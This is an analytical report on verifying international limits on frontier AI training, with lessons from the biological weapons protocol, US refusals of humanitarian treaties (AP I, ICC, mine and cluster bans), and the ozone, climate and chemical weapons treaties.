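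Inspectors could still miss a training run that a company spread over many small sites, each below the size that requires monitoring. Better methods also weaken any ceiling on computing power over time. Estimates that Barnett collects suggest that the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls between threefold and sixtyfold a year. Even at the slowest rate, a model trained at the ceiling in five years would match one that takes 243 times as much computing power today. Finke's ceiling allows for this on purpose, but a rival could therefore obey the limit and still build something far more capable than anything the members had in mind when they signed.

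The only remedy is to limit research as well, which is even harder to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check such limits, some of them aimed at secret projects. Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers, and estimate that the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. They would also place American and Chinese auditors inside some high-risk organisations, which leading developers would probably strongly oppose.

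### Chips that report on themselves

A chip that could prove it had complied with the rules, without revealing anything else, would solve much of this. In *Part III* of a series on such chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe how rivals might come to trust one. A small "guarantee processor" would sit next to the AI chip, and both would be sealed in a case that disables them if anyone tampers with it. The processor could confirm, for instance, that a training run had stayed below the ceiling without revealing the code.

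Each country would worry that the other had built in a secret weakness. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest designing the processor jointly, or using two, one made by each side. The device would lock unless both gave the same answer. That might add about 10% to the cost of a chip instead of 5%.

Inspectors would also have to check that factories built the devices correctly. If they test a random share *p* of the devices, the chance of picking at least one of *n* altered devices is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testing one in every thousand would give them a 63% chance of picking an altered device if 1,000 were altered, about 10% if 100 were, and 0.1% if only one was. A large secret training run would need many altered chips, but Aarne and Petrie note that one might be enough to steal a powerful model. The system would therefore be much better at enforcing a ceiling than at protecting the leader's secrets.

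Nobody has yet built a version of this chip that could withstand a determined government. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues thought a good version would take two to five years to develop, plus time to manufacture new chips or refit old ones. In 2026, Barnett said the work on monitoring was at an early stage and had to get beyond prototypes and demonstrations.

A leading state or developer could agree today to count chips, watch large data centres and admit inspectors to them without giving away much of its lead. But it could not yet prove what a training run contained without showing a rival how it trains its models.

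### The biological weapons protocol

The United States rejected an inspection system over this same problem in 2001. After the Soviet programme came to light, members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent more than six years negotiating a protocol to add inspectors. Countries would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories. A new organisation would have visited some of these at random and investigated suspected violations.

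That July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations the United States could not support the text and that redrafting would not fix it. He argued that it would do little to detect or deter cheating. A plant that makes vaccines can also make a weapon, and its owners can clean the equipment before visitors arrive. He also said visits would endanger the secrets of American companies and of the government's biodefence research. The United States had the world's largest biotechnology industry, so it had the most to lose from industrial spying.

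Both objections had some force, but they were connected. American negotiators had themselves pressed for less intrusive visits to protect those secrets, and critics complained that this had made the protocol worse at catching cheats. A leading state can easily end up weakening inspections to protect its companies and then rejecting them as too weak.

Other countries could have gone ahead without the United States but chose not to, and the convention still has no inspectors. American companies kept their secrets, but the United States gave up a way to inspect foreign laboratories that was perhaps not very effective.

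AI is easier to inspect than biology in one important way, because training a frontier model takes a huge building full of rare chips, while a dangerous germ can grow in a small room. This advantage will shrink as better methods reduce the number of chips needed for a dangerous model.

### When a condition is a refusal

A rival may suspect, with some historical reason, that the leader has chosen conditions nobody can meet. In 1946 the United States asked Stalin to open his country to inspectors and give up his veto, and in 2001 it rejected an inspection protocol without proposing an alternative. When David Sacks says of China that "we can't verify," he could mean that verification is a problem to solve or that there is no point in discussing an agreement.

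A leader's behaviour helps to show whether it really wants to join. A government that did would say exactly what evidence would satisfy it, accept the same inspections at home, and pay for the missing technology. Barnett recommends that governments fund research on chip monitoring or require manufacturers to build it in. That would be a cheap way for the United States to show that it was sincere, and the results would be useful even if the talks failed.

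China could use conditions in the same way. For example, it could demand equal access to chips before admitting any inspectors, knowing that Congress would probably object.

### What waiting costs

The opposite worry is that the United States will wait for perfect verification until it no longer has a lead to bargain with. A lead of six to eight months is much shorter than the two to five years that self-reporting chips may take. The lead could last or even grow over that time, since both countries keep advancing, but the United States would be betting that it will still be ahead several generations of models from now.

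Barnett worries instead that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI at all. Chips are spreading to more places, and researchers keep publishing ways to train models across scattered sites. Some of these changes would be very hard to undo. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy of a model is gone. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to watch even small groups of chips.

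A leader that waits could therefore find its conditions harder to meet. Better monitoring chips would help, but by then there would be more hidden hardware and more efficient methods. Barnett admits that nobody can say where the point of no return lies, so it is hard to know how urgent this is.

The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with a similar problem by limiting only what they could check. They could not agree on inspections for underground nuclear tests, so in 1963 they and Britain banned tests everywhere else, where each could detect violations from a distance. The ban worked, but both countries moved their testing underground, and the United States carried out most of its tests after signing. A ceiling on only the largest data centres could begin much sooner than a complete agreement, but it would probably push competition into training methods, where inspectors can see the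 least.

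## What dominant powers gained and lost by refusing humanitarian treaties

Humanitarian treaties are meant to limit the suffering that war causes, and most have little effect on the balance of power. The United States has refused four that much of the world accepted, and other countries went ahead without it each time. These cases give some idea of what a leading power keeps and loses by staying out of a treaty that others adopt.

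| Treaty | Parties | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) | About 175 | Signed, not ratified | Party | Party |
| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | 162 | Never signed | Never signed | Never signed |
| Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court (1998) | About 120 | Signed in 2000, renounced in 2002 | Signed in 2000, renounced in 2016 | Never signed |
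| Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) | 112 | Never signed | Never signed | Never signed |

### The 1977 Protocol

The First Additional Protocol updates the Geneva Conventions of 1949 for wars between countries. It made the duties to spare civilians in attacks part of treaty law, and it forbids armies to retaliate against civilians for an enemy's crimes. American diplomats helped write it, and the United States signed it in December 1977.

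In January 1987 President Reagan announced that he would not ask the Senate to approve Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which he called "fundamentally and irreconcilably flawed." The Protocol treats wars against colonial rule, foreign occupation and racist governments as international wars, so a group's legal protection could depend on its cause. It also lets some fighters who hide among civilians keep the rights of soldiers, as long as they carry their weapons openly while preparing and carrying out an attack. Reagan thought this would reward terrorists and endanger civilians. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had other objections, including to the limits on retaliation and on attacking dams and nuclear power stations.

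By staying out of the Protocol, the United States kept the freedom to deny such fighters the status of prisoners of war. President George W. Bush denied it to Taliban and al-Qaeda captives in 2002, though the Protocol would not have stopped him even if the United States had joined. It binds a party only in wars against other parties, or against opponents who accept its rules, and Afghanistan did not join until 2009, nor Iraq until 2010.

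Britain had some of the same worries but joined in 1998. It declared that the rule on fighters without uniforms applied only in occupied territory and in wars of national liberation, and reserved a right to retaliate if an enemy deliberately attacked British civilians. The United States could have tried something similar, so calling the treaty "irreconcilably" flawed was probably too strong.

The American government also accepts much of the Protocol as customary law. In the same month as Reagan's announcement, a State Department lawyer, Michael Matheson, described the parts that the government supported, including the bans on attacking civilians and on starving them as a method of war, and the basic rights of detainees. In 2011 the Obama administration said it would respect those detainees' rights in international wars "out of a sense of legal obligation," the phrase lawyers use for custom.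 In the 2015 edition of its manual on the law of war, the Pentagon denied that commanders had a legal duty to presume that people and objects are civilian. In 2023 it changed the manual to instruct commanders to presume this unless they have information to the contrary. The Protocol has a similar rule.

By staying out, the United States has mainly lost influence over law that it largely follows. In 2005 the International Committee of the Red Cross published a list of 161 rules that it considered customary, many of them close to the Protocol's. American officials objected the next year that the Red Cross had relied too much on what governments say and too little on what their armies do. The objection is reasonable, but a country that had joined with reservations could have pointed to a clearer record. Staying out has also made it harder to work with allies. When NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999,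 Britain and Germany had duties under the Protocol that the United States did not, and allied lawyers sometimes disagreed about the same target. Over almost 40 years of refusal, these losses have been fairly minor, and so has the freedom that the United States preserved.

### The International Criminal Court

The Rome Statute created a permanent court to try people for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes, and later for aggression. In July 1998, 120 states voted for it and seven, including the United States, China and Israel, voted against. American negotiators had wanted the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto, to control which cases reached the court. They feared that a prosecutor with a political motive would target American soldiers, who serve abroad in larger numbers than any other country's.

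Refusing to join the International Criminal Court did not protect American citizens from being tried there. The court can try people of any nationality for war crimes, crimes against humanity or genocide committed on a member's territory. The United States objects that this subjects its citizens to a treaty it never accepted. Defenders of the court reply that a country may always try foreigners for crimes committed on its soil, and that members have passed this power to the court. The treaty does give some protection to citizens of all countries, including nonmembers, because the court must stand aside when a suspect's own country genuinely investigates.

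Americans might have been safer from prosecution by the International Criminal Court in its first few years if the United States had joined. A new party could refuse the court's jurisdiction over war crimes by its own nationals for seven years, as France did, an option non-parties didn't have. President Clinton signed the court's treaty on December 31, 2000, the last day for signing, mostly to keep some influence over the court. But he advised his successor not to send the treaty to the Senate until the court had dealt with American concerns. In May 2002 the Bush administration told the United Nations that the United States would not join.

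The United States then tried to use pressure to get the protection that staying out of the International Criminal Court had not given it. In June 2002 it vetoed the renewal of a UN mission in Bosnia, and the Security Council agreed that for a year the court would not prosecute peacekeepers from countries that had not joined it. The council renewed the exemption once. In 2004, soon after photographs showed American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, the United States gave up seeking another renewal.

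The Bush administration also asked other governments to promise never to hand Americans to the International Criminal Court without American consent. About 100 signed these bilateral immunity agreements. Congress had passed a law in August 2002 that cut off military aid to members of the court that refused to sign, apart from NATO members and some other close allies. (The same law lets the president use "all means necessary and appropriate" to free Americans held by the court, and critics call it the Hague Invasion Act.) In July 2003 the administration suspended about $48 million in military aid to 35 countries, and Congress later extended the penalty to some economic aid.

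The sums were tiny for the United States, but American generals disliked the result. Much of the aid paid for training foreign officers, who tend to keep their American contacts for the rest of their careers. General Bantz Craddock, who commanded American forces in Latin America, told Congress in 2005 that China was filling the gap. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice compared the cuts to shooting oneself in the foot. Between 2006 and 2008 Congress removed the restrictions on military aid. The political scientist Judith Kelley found that many governments refused to sign because they valued the court or felt bound by their promise to it, so the policy punished some countries for keeping their commitments, which the United States usually wants its partners to do.

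Nobody has tested the immunity agreements in a real case. By the end of 2025 the court had never charged an American, though it came fairly close. In March 2020 its judges allowed an investigation in Afghanistan, a member since 2003, that covered alleged torture by American soldiers and the CIA. The first Trump administration put sanctions on the prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, and President Biden lifted them in 2021. That September the next prosecutor, Karim Khan, said he would concentrate on the Taliban and Islamic State because his resources were limited. American pressure may have influenced him. If so, it was American power that protected the soldiers, and the United States could have applied much of the same pressure as a party to the treaty.

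The United States has also found the International Criminal Court useful. It let the Security Council refer the war in Darfur to the court in 2005, and it voted to refer Libya in 2011. When the court issued a warrant for President Putin in 2023, President Biden called it justified, even though Russia is not a party and the court's authority came from Ukraine's consent. That made it awkward for the United States to argue that the court had no power over citizens of non-parties when it issued warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister in November 2024.

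Trump ordered new sanctions on International Criminal Court officials in February 2025, and by the end of the year they covered eight judges and three prosecutors. The sanctions freeze any assets these officials have in the United States and prohibit Americans from doing business with them. Some judges lost bank cards and accounts with American companies. In December, Reuters reported that Washington had threatened to sanction the whole court unless its members changed its founding treaty to rule out prosecuting Trump and his senior officials.

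In response, 79 countries issued a joint statement defending the court, and the court decided to replace its Microsoft office software with a German open-source package. The court is a small customer, but a leading power that wants other governments to run on its technology has some reason to worry when a customer leaves because it fears being cut off.

The United States has influenced the International Criminal Court without joining it. American diplomats attended a 2010 conference in Kampala as observers, where the parties agreed that the court could not try citizens of non-parties for aggression. Still, refusing this treaty harmed the United States much more than refusing the Protocol did, mostly because it went on to fight the treaty.

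### How the mine and cluster bans got past the veto

Governments first tried to deal with landmines in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any party can block a text. In May 1996 they agreed on stricter rules for mines, but no ban. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to return within 14 months to sign a complete ban on antipersonnel mines, the kind that a person sets off.

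The United States wanted to negotiate a land mine ban in the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus and includes Russia and China. *U.S. Seeks Global Land Mine Ban* (Kozaryn, 1997) reported the American proposal in January 1997, but negotiations there never started. In September the United States joined the Canadian-led talks in Oslo, where two-thirds of the delegations could adopt a text. It asked for an exception for Korea, a long transition period, permission to keep the antipersonnel mines that it packed together with antitank mines, and a right to leave the treaty during a war. The other delegations refused, and Clinton did not sign the treaty when 122 countries signed it that December.

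Norway used the same approach for cluster munitions, which open in the air and scatter small bombs over a wide area, after talks in the older convention stalled in 2006. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues) describes four differences between Norway's Oslo Process and the older convention. Countries had to accept the goal of a ban before they could take part, they set a two-year deadline, they could make decisions by vote, and campaign groups sat alongside governments. The delegates adopted the treaty in Dublin in May 2008. Some campaigners now hope to repeat this with autonomous weapons.

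The United States stayed away from the cluster munition talks, but its allies attended, and leaked diplomatic cables show that Washington pressed them on joint military operations, according to New Kontinent. The treaty lets its parties fight alongside countries that use cluster munitions. The United States therefore got most of the protection it cared about without attending, but only because the negotiators wanted to keep NATO members such as Britain and Germany in the treaty.

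The United States had less success in 2011, when its diplomats supported a weaker agreement in the older forum, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The agreement would have banned many old cluster munitions and allowed newer ones. About 50 countries objected, mostly because they had already accepted a complete ban and did not want a second treaty that permitted some of the weapons it prohibited. Because the forum decided by consensus, they could block the agreement, just as the United States had been able to block earlier proposals there.

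### Landmines

The American military refused the mine ban mainly because it thought mines would slow a North Korean invasion of South Korea. The treaty also forbids its parties to help anyone else use mines, and an American general would command South Korean forces in a war. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States* (2020) quotes James Hollingsworth, a former commander of American forces in Korea, who thought the mines had "minimal" value there and hindered a mobile army. The minefields in and near the demilitarised zone belong to South Korea, and the United States maintains none anywhere.

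American use of mines had nearly ended before the treaty existed. In the 1991 Gulf War, American forces took more than 2.2 million mines to the region and used about 118,000, all designed to self-destruct after a set time, according to GAO's *Military Operations* (2002). When GAO, which audits the government for Congress, asked what these mines had achieved, the Pentagon provided no evidence that they had killed any enemy soldiers, destroyed any equipment or restricted the enemy's movements.

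Some commanders had been reluctant to use mines at all. They worried about killing their own soldiers and having to cross ground they had mined, since more of the mines failed than expected and units did not always report where they had put them. Mines killed or injured 81 Americans in that war, 6% of all American casualties. GAO could not trace any of these 81 casualties to American mines, although the cause of many other casualties was unclear. In 1995 Alfred Gray, a retired head of the Marine Corps, said of earlier wars, "We kill more Americans with our own mines than we do anyone else," according to FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group.

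The US government has confirmed that its forces have used only one antipersonnel mine since 1991, in Afghanistan in 2002. The United States exported more than 5.6 million antipersonnel mines to 38 countries between 1969 and 1992, when Congress banned exports, and last manufactured them in 1997. Its stockpile fell from about 10.4 million in 2002 to just over 3 million in 2014. These figures come from the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor.

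Official policy has changed much more often than conduct has. *Recommit to Restraint in U.S. Cluster Munitions Policy* (Basmaci and Chappell) describes similar reversals on cluster munitions.

| President | Antipersonnel mines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | Refused to sign the ban but aimed to join by 2006 | Used them in Yugoslavia in 1999 |
| George W. Bush | Dropped that aim in 2004 and gave up mines that do not self-destruct, from 2011 | Used them in Afghanistan and Iraq, then planned in 2008 to phase out unreliable ones |
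| Obama | Limited use to Korea in 2014 | Kept the phase-out plan, with one reported strike, in Yemen in 2009 |
| Trump, first term | Allowed self-destructing mines anywhere in 2020 | Dropped the phase-out deadline in 2017 |
| Biden | Limited use to Korea again in 2022, then sent mines to Ukraine in 2024 | Sent them to Ukraine at least seven times |
| Trump, second term | Allowed self-destructing mines anywhere in December 2025 | Ordered a new type in 2025 |

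The first Trump administration cited competition with other great powers as a reason for changing its mine policy, Garamone of the Pentagon's news service reported in 2020. In his memorandum (Department of War, 2025), Pete Hegseth instead cites a more dangerous world and argues that mines let a small force hold off a larger one by slowing it and steering it into American fire. The memorandum lets senior field commanders decide when to use mines, but it keeps the ban on mines without self-destruct mechanisms and requires every mine to destroy itself within 30 days. That is stricter than the older convention, which the United States has ratified.

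For most of this period, staying out of the Mine Ban Treaty did the United States little harm beyond embarrassment and some trouble with logistics. In 2001 it kept 1.7 million antipersonnel mines in twelve foreign countries, five of which belonged to the treaty, according to Human Rights Watch (2001). Before the invasion of Iraq, POGO, a group that monitors the American government, pointed out that Qatar might break the treaty if it let American mines cross its territory.

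The freedom to export mines became useful to the United States in November 2024. *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine* (Mutalov, 2024) reports that Biden approved sending antipersonnel mines to Ukraine to help it slow Russian soldiers advancing on foot. Ukraine violated the treaty by accepting the mines, but the United States did not violate it by sending them because it had never joined.

### Cluster munitions

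The American argument for cluster munitions was stronger than the one for mines. A single cluster shell can hit many soldiers or vehicles across a large area, and the Pentagon said in 2008 that it would take more ordinary shells to do the same job, which might cause more destruction. But many of the small bombs do not explode when they land. Basmaci and Chappell give failure rates of 2 to 40%, depending on the weapon and the conditions, and civilians keep finding the duds for decades.

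In three weeks of fighting in Iraq in 2003, American forces used almost 11,000 cluster munitions containing about 1.8 million bomblets, by Human Rights Watch's count. They nearly stopped using cluster munitions after that, five years before the treaty banning them was adopted. Their only reported use from then until 2026 was a strike in Yemen.

The United States kept its stockpile, however, and it later proved useful. By the summer of 2023 Ukraine was firing ordinary artillery shells faster than its supporters could make them. Biden agreed in July to send cluster shells instead, calling it a difficult decision, and made at least seven transfers by October 2024. American law bans exporting cluster munitions with a failure rate above 1%, but it lets the president override the ban for vital security reasons. A member of the treaty could not have made these transfers. The large stock of old shells,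 which the United States no longer planned to use, helped it support Ukraine without sending its own soldiers.

The United States Institute of Peace argued at the time that the transfer weakened American leadership, because Washington was supplying a weapon it had condemned Russia for using. Britain, Canada and Spain publicly distanced themselves from the decision, but they continued to support Ukraine alongside the United States, so the quarrel did little lasting damage. Basmaci and Chappell point to a more practical problem, arguing that Germany broke its treaty obligations by letting the shells pass through its territory.

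The same problem may soon affect Bulgaria, another party to the treaty. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress that it was ready to let Türkiye send its old American-designed cluster munitions to Ukraine. A Bulgarian company would help with the transfer, according to Handicap International's *Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye Seeks to Transfer US Cluster Munitions to Ukraine* (2026) reports that the proposed deal includes more than 10 million bomblets, most of them in shells that the American army retired in 1994.

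The United States now seems to want cluster munitions for its own use again. In September 2025 the Pentagon signed a contract worth up to $829 million with Tomer, an Israeli state-owned company, for the XM1208, a new cluster shell that releases nine bomblets. The Army told The Intercept (2026) that the shell had passed all its tests and complied with the Pentagon's policy on cluster munitions. In December it asked American companies whether they could make 30,000 a year. Israel had announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making cluster munitions, but the American order restarted production, as Mines Action Canada notes.

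In the same month, December 2025, 138 countries voted for the UN's annual resolution supporting the treaty, including 25 that have not joined it. The United States voted no for the first time, according to Handicap International, and Russia was the only other country to do so.

### Whether treaties change countries outside them

Bower's *Norm development without the great powers* asks whether a treaty can create a widely respected standard when the most powerful countries reject it. In a later article, Bower argued that the mine ban had done so and had changed even the United States' conduct. On this view, countries care what others think of them, and a treaty that most of the world has joined makes a weapon shameful for everyone. Bergstrom's *The United States should drop its opposition to a killer robot treaty* (2019) also credits the two treaties with creating a "powerful stigma."

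Bower's strongest evidence is what American officials said and planned. Just after refusing the treaty, Clinton set a date for joining it. According to *U.S. Antipersonnel Landmine Use Policy*, a briefing for Congress, the Biden administration said in 2022 that it would align its policy outside Korea with the treaty's main provisions. The Pentagon also spent years studying alternatives, and it planned to modernise one mine system and replace another in ways that would reportedly comply with the treaty. This work strongly suggests that the military felt pressure from the treaty.

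The competing explanation is that the American military gave up mines because it had little use for them. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, reviewed attempts to restrict weapons from ancient times onwards and concluded that a weapon's military value matters most, though they do not think bans work only on useless weapons. They argue that during a war, soldiers hold back because they fear the enemy will retaliate, not because the world disapproves.

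The dates support this second explanation. The United States last bought long-lived mines in 1990, last used mines on a large scale in 1991 and stopped exporting them in 1992, but the treaty opened for signature only in December 1997. Bower's side can answer that the campaign against mines was already under way, and that the same public pressure produced both the treaty and the American restraint. That is plausible for exports, which Congress banned after lobbying by Senator Patrick Leahy and others. It is less plausible for battlefield use, because commanders had avoided mines for their own reasons.

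The shrinking stockpile is also weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the fall seems to have come from writing off old mines that the military no longer wanted. A 2010 Pentagon document cited by the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor listed 7.2 million antipersonnel mines separately from the main stockpile, as unusable, surplus or apparently awaiting disposal. Adding those to the 3 million that the Pentagon reported in 2014 gives roughly the total for 2002.

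American forces also avoided antivehicle mines, which the treaty does not ban. Human Rights Watch (2004) found that they had used no mines in their recent fighting in Afghanistan and Iraq. In 2011 the United States also stopped using antivehicle mines that do not self-destruct, according to an earlier edition of Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States*. If fear of disapproval had been holding American commanders back, they should have avoided only antipersonnel mines. They avoided both kinds, as we would expect if neither was much use to them.

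When a weapon becomes useful again, most of the restraint should survive if the treaty was responsible for it, but should end quickly if the military had simply lost interest. The war in Ukraine has been close to an experiment on this question, and the results favor the second explanation. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions after about 17 months of war and antipersonnel mines 16 months after that. It has since loosened its own policy on mines and resumed buying cluster munitions.

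Even countries that had joined the mine ban left it when they felt threatened. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice between June and August 2025 (Human Rights Watch, 2025), and all had left by February 2026. They cited the "security situation in our region" (Los Angeles Times, *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high*, 2026), a reference to Russia. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million antipersonnel mines, and Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028 (The National, *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria*, 2026). Lithuania had already become the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty, in March 2025, and at least 47 countries condemned its withdrawal (Human Rights Watch, 2025).

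A party to the mine ban can withdraw on six months' notice, but not while it is at war, a rule the United States had tried to change in 1997. Ukraine therefore could not leave, and in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) considers this unlawful and says that Ukraine has since made and used antipersonnel mines. A country that joins under such a rule has to decide before a war starts whether it will need the weapon.

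For most countries, the treaties have still made a difference. The parties to the mine ban have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and only Ukraine and Greece still hold stocks in violation of it. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports no confirmed use of cluster munitions since 2008 by any party to the treaty banning them, and UN News (2025) counted ten countries that had used them in 15 years, all outside the treaty. Countries that expected to need the weapon may have stayed out, so the treaty may not explain all of this record. But without it, at least one of the more than 100 parties would very likely have used cluster munitions.

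Among the non-parties, Russia has used both landmines and cluster munitions heavily in Ukraine. China's restraint is poor evidence for either side, because China has fought no major war since the treaties opened. Supporters of the cluster munitions ban point out that Israel and Cambodia, which have not joined, protested when they believed enemies had used cluster munitions against them. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) takes this as a sign of stigma. But protesting requires very little of a state. In 2026 the American admiral in charge of forces in the Middle East called Iran's cluster munitions "inherently indiscriminate" months after the Pentagon had ordered its own.

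USIP goes further and claims that once a weapons treaty takes effect, it creates a customary rule that binds even states that haven't joined. That is wrong as a general statement, and in this case the states most affected kept their weapons and said openly that they were free to use them.

The treaties have probably affected when and how non-parties act more than whether they act. Ukraine asked for American cluster munitions in 2022, but the Biden administration held back until ordinary shells were running short, partly because so many allies had banned the weapons. The administration then refused to say how many cluster munitions it had sent. The antipersonnel mines it supplied had batteries that run out within weeks, and Ukraine promised not to use them in populated areas. A leading power should count these effects as a disadvantage of staying out, but they are considerably smaller than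 Bower's argument implies.

Bower's claims about the International Criminal Court are more modest. Birdsall's *Review* of the book that grew out of this work, published by E-International Relations, notes that powerful countries have a larger role in the court's system and can therefore obstruct it more easily. Birdsall reports that Bower finds a "mutual accommodation" in which the non-parties limited both the court and their own options. American support for the warrant against Putin is a good example. Bower concludes that going ahead without the great powers did the two causes no net harm. The sanctions since 2025 are a reason to doubt this for the court, because its judges need banks and software companies that will not defy the American government.

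Internal government records would be better evidence. They would support Bower if they showed that commanders asked for a banned weapon because they thought it would help, and that officials refused because allies would object. If nobody asked, that would support the other side. Spending is also informative, since a military that pays extra for a legal substitute must both need the weapon and care about the ban.

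Iran may soon provide a similar test. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) quotes a report in which researchers who studied photographs and videos think American forces may have dropped antivehicle mines in or near populated areas there in March 2026. The suspected system, called GATOR, normally scatters antivehicle and antipersonnel mines together. If American forces removed the antipersonnel mines first, they weakened a weapon they wanted to use, which would be hard to explain without the treaty.

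## Treaties on the sea, the atmosphere and chemical weapons

The United States refused all four humanitarian treaties, so we can learn little from them about what persuades a leading power to join a treaty. But it has accepted demanding treaties on other subjects. One phased out a group of chemicals that an American company led the world in making, and another let foreign inspectors into American factories.

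### The ozone and climate treaties

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from radiation that causes skin cancer. At the time, the United States used nearly half of the world's CFCs, and the American company DuPont was the largest producer.

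Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, industrial countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. The United States had wanted a cut of 95%, while the European Community had wanted only a freeze. The US Senate approved the treaty unanimously. Governments later strengthened it to require a complete phase-out, and every country has now joined.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 would have required the United States to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 7% below their 1990 level by 2008–2012. Months before negotiators finished the text, the Senate voted 95–0 against any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy or would not also limit developing countries' emissions. The Clinton administration signed the protocol anyway but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

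Party politics does not easily explain this difference, since Ronald Reagan, a Republican, supported the Montreal Protocol, and no senator of either party publicly supported ratifying Kyoto. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) argues that both decisions followed from what Americans expected to gain and lose. For Montreal it uses estimates by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and for Kyoto those of the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. The table gives the effects on the United States in billions of dollars, at 1985 prices for Montreal and 1990 prices for Kyoto.

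| | Benefits | Costs | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, if all parties comply | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| Montreal, if only the United States acts | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Kyoto, if all parties comply | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| Kyoto, if only the United States acts | 0 | 325 | −325 |

On these figures, the United States would have gained about $170 for every dollar it spent on the Montreal Protocol, mostly because fewer Americans would die of skin cancer. Cutting CFCs would have been worthwhile for the country even if no others had done so. But acting alone would not have protected the ozone layer for long. The EPA expected half of it to disappear by 2100 if nobody acted, 49% if only the United States did, and 1.2% under the treaty.

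The Kyoto Protocol would have returned about four cents in benefits for every dollar spent. It did not limit emissions from China, India or other developing countries, where they were growing fastest, and Nordhaus and Boyer calculated that it would reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100.

These estimates are open to several objections. Economists usually give less weight to benefits that come later, and the Montreal estimate reduced later benefits by less than the Kyoto estimate did, so the two are not strictly comparable. The cost of Kyoto was also very uncertain, with Nordhaus and Boyer's figures ranging from $91 billion if all countries could trade emission permits to $852 billion without effective trading. Clinton's advisers expected modest costs, but his Department of Energy projected that the price of petrol could rise by more than a third. Magraw (2008), in *The Worst of Times, or "It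 Wouldn't Be Cool"*, questioned the comparison between the two treaties and the use of cost-benefit analysis to explain them.

Sunstein's argument still holds despite most of this, because it depends on what American politicians believed at the time, not on whether they were right. It explains why the United States refused Kyoto but does not show that refusing was wise. By 2012 Sunstein was arguing that the benefits of a sensible climate agreement would greatly outweigh its costs, according to Physics Today's *Does Reagan's cost–benefit thinking on ozone show the way on climate?* (2012).

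### Companies with a substitute to sell

The Montreal Protocol was cheap for the United States partly because Americans had already given up many uses of CFCs. Consumers cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half after scientists warned in 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, and in 1978 the EPA banned CFCs in most sprays. When the American government began to support international controls in 1983, it was asking other countries to adopt a ban it already had.

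A DuPont executive told senators in the 1970s that the link between CFCs and ozone was "purely speculative", and the company lobbied against the strictest rules. It did not support an international limit until 1986, after scientists had discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica and American producers had made progress on safe substitutes. Sunstein considers the reasons for the change unclear, but CFCs were not very profitable, DuPont cared about its public image, and it probably expected to do better than foreign companies in a market for substitutes. European officials suspected that American producers had developed the substitutes in secret.

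A company that switches to a more expensive substitute needs its competitors to switch too. DuPont warned that CFC production might otherwise move to countries outside the treaty. To prevent this, the Montreal Protocol required its parties to stop buying CFCs from non-parties and, later, to stop selling to them. A country that stayed out would lose most of its export market and its foreign suppliers. These rules would have hurt the United States if it had refused to join, but their main effect was to protect American companies from being undercut.

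Britain's behaviour supports the same explanation. *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Orszag and Dinan, 2008) points out that Britain was reluctant to limit CFCs but became an active supporter of limits on greenhouse gases, the reverse of the American pattern. Britain exported a lot of CFCs, and its main producer, Imperial Chemical Industries, opposed controls until it saw that it could profit from substitutes.

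On climate, several countries had already done much of what they promised. By 1997 British emissions were 5% below their 1990 level, and German emissions were 10% below it because East German industry had collapsed. Russia agreed only to stay at its 1990 level, but its emissions had already fallen to about 70% of that, so it had permits to sell. The United States had not already made such cuts, and its energy companies had no cheap substitute for coal and oil.

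The United States also suffered little for staying out of the Kyoto Protocol. Other governments criticised the decision loudly, but the treaty contained no trade restrictions against non-parties and did little to punish members that missed their targets. Canada ratified it, missed its target by a wide margin and announced in 2011 that it was leaving.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and requires its parties to destroy those they have. Its inspectors visit private chemical plants as well as military sites. A party can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any suspicious place in another party's territory. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the other party may not refuse.

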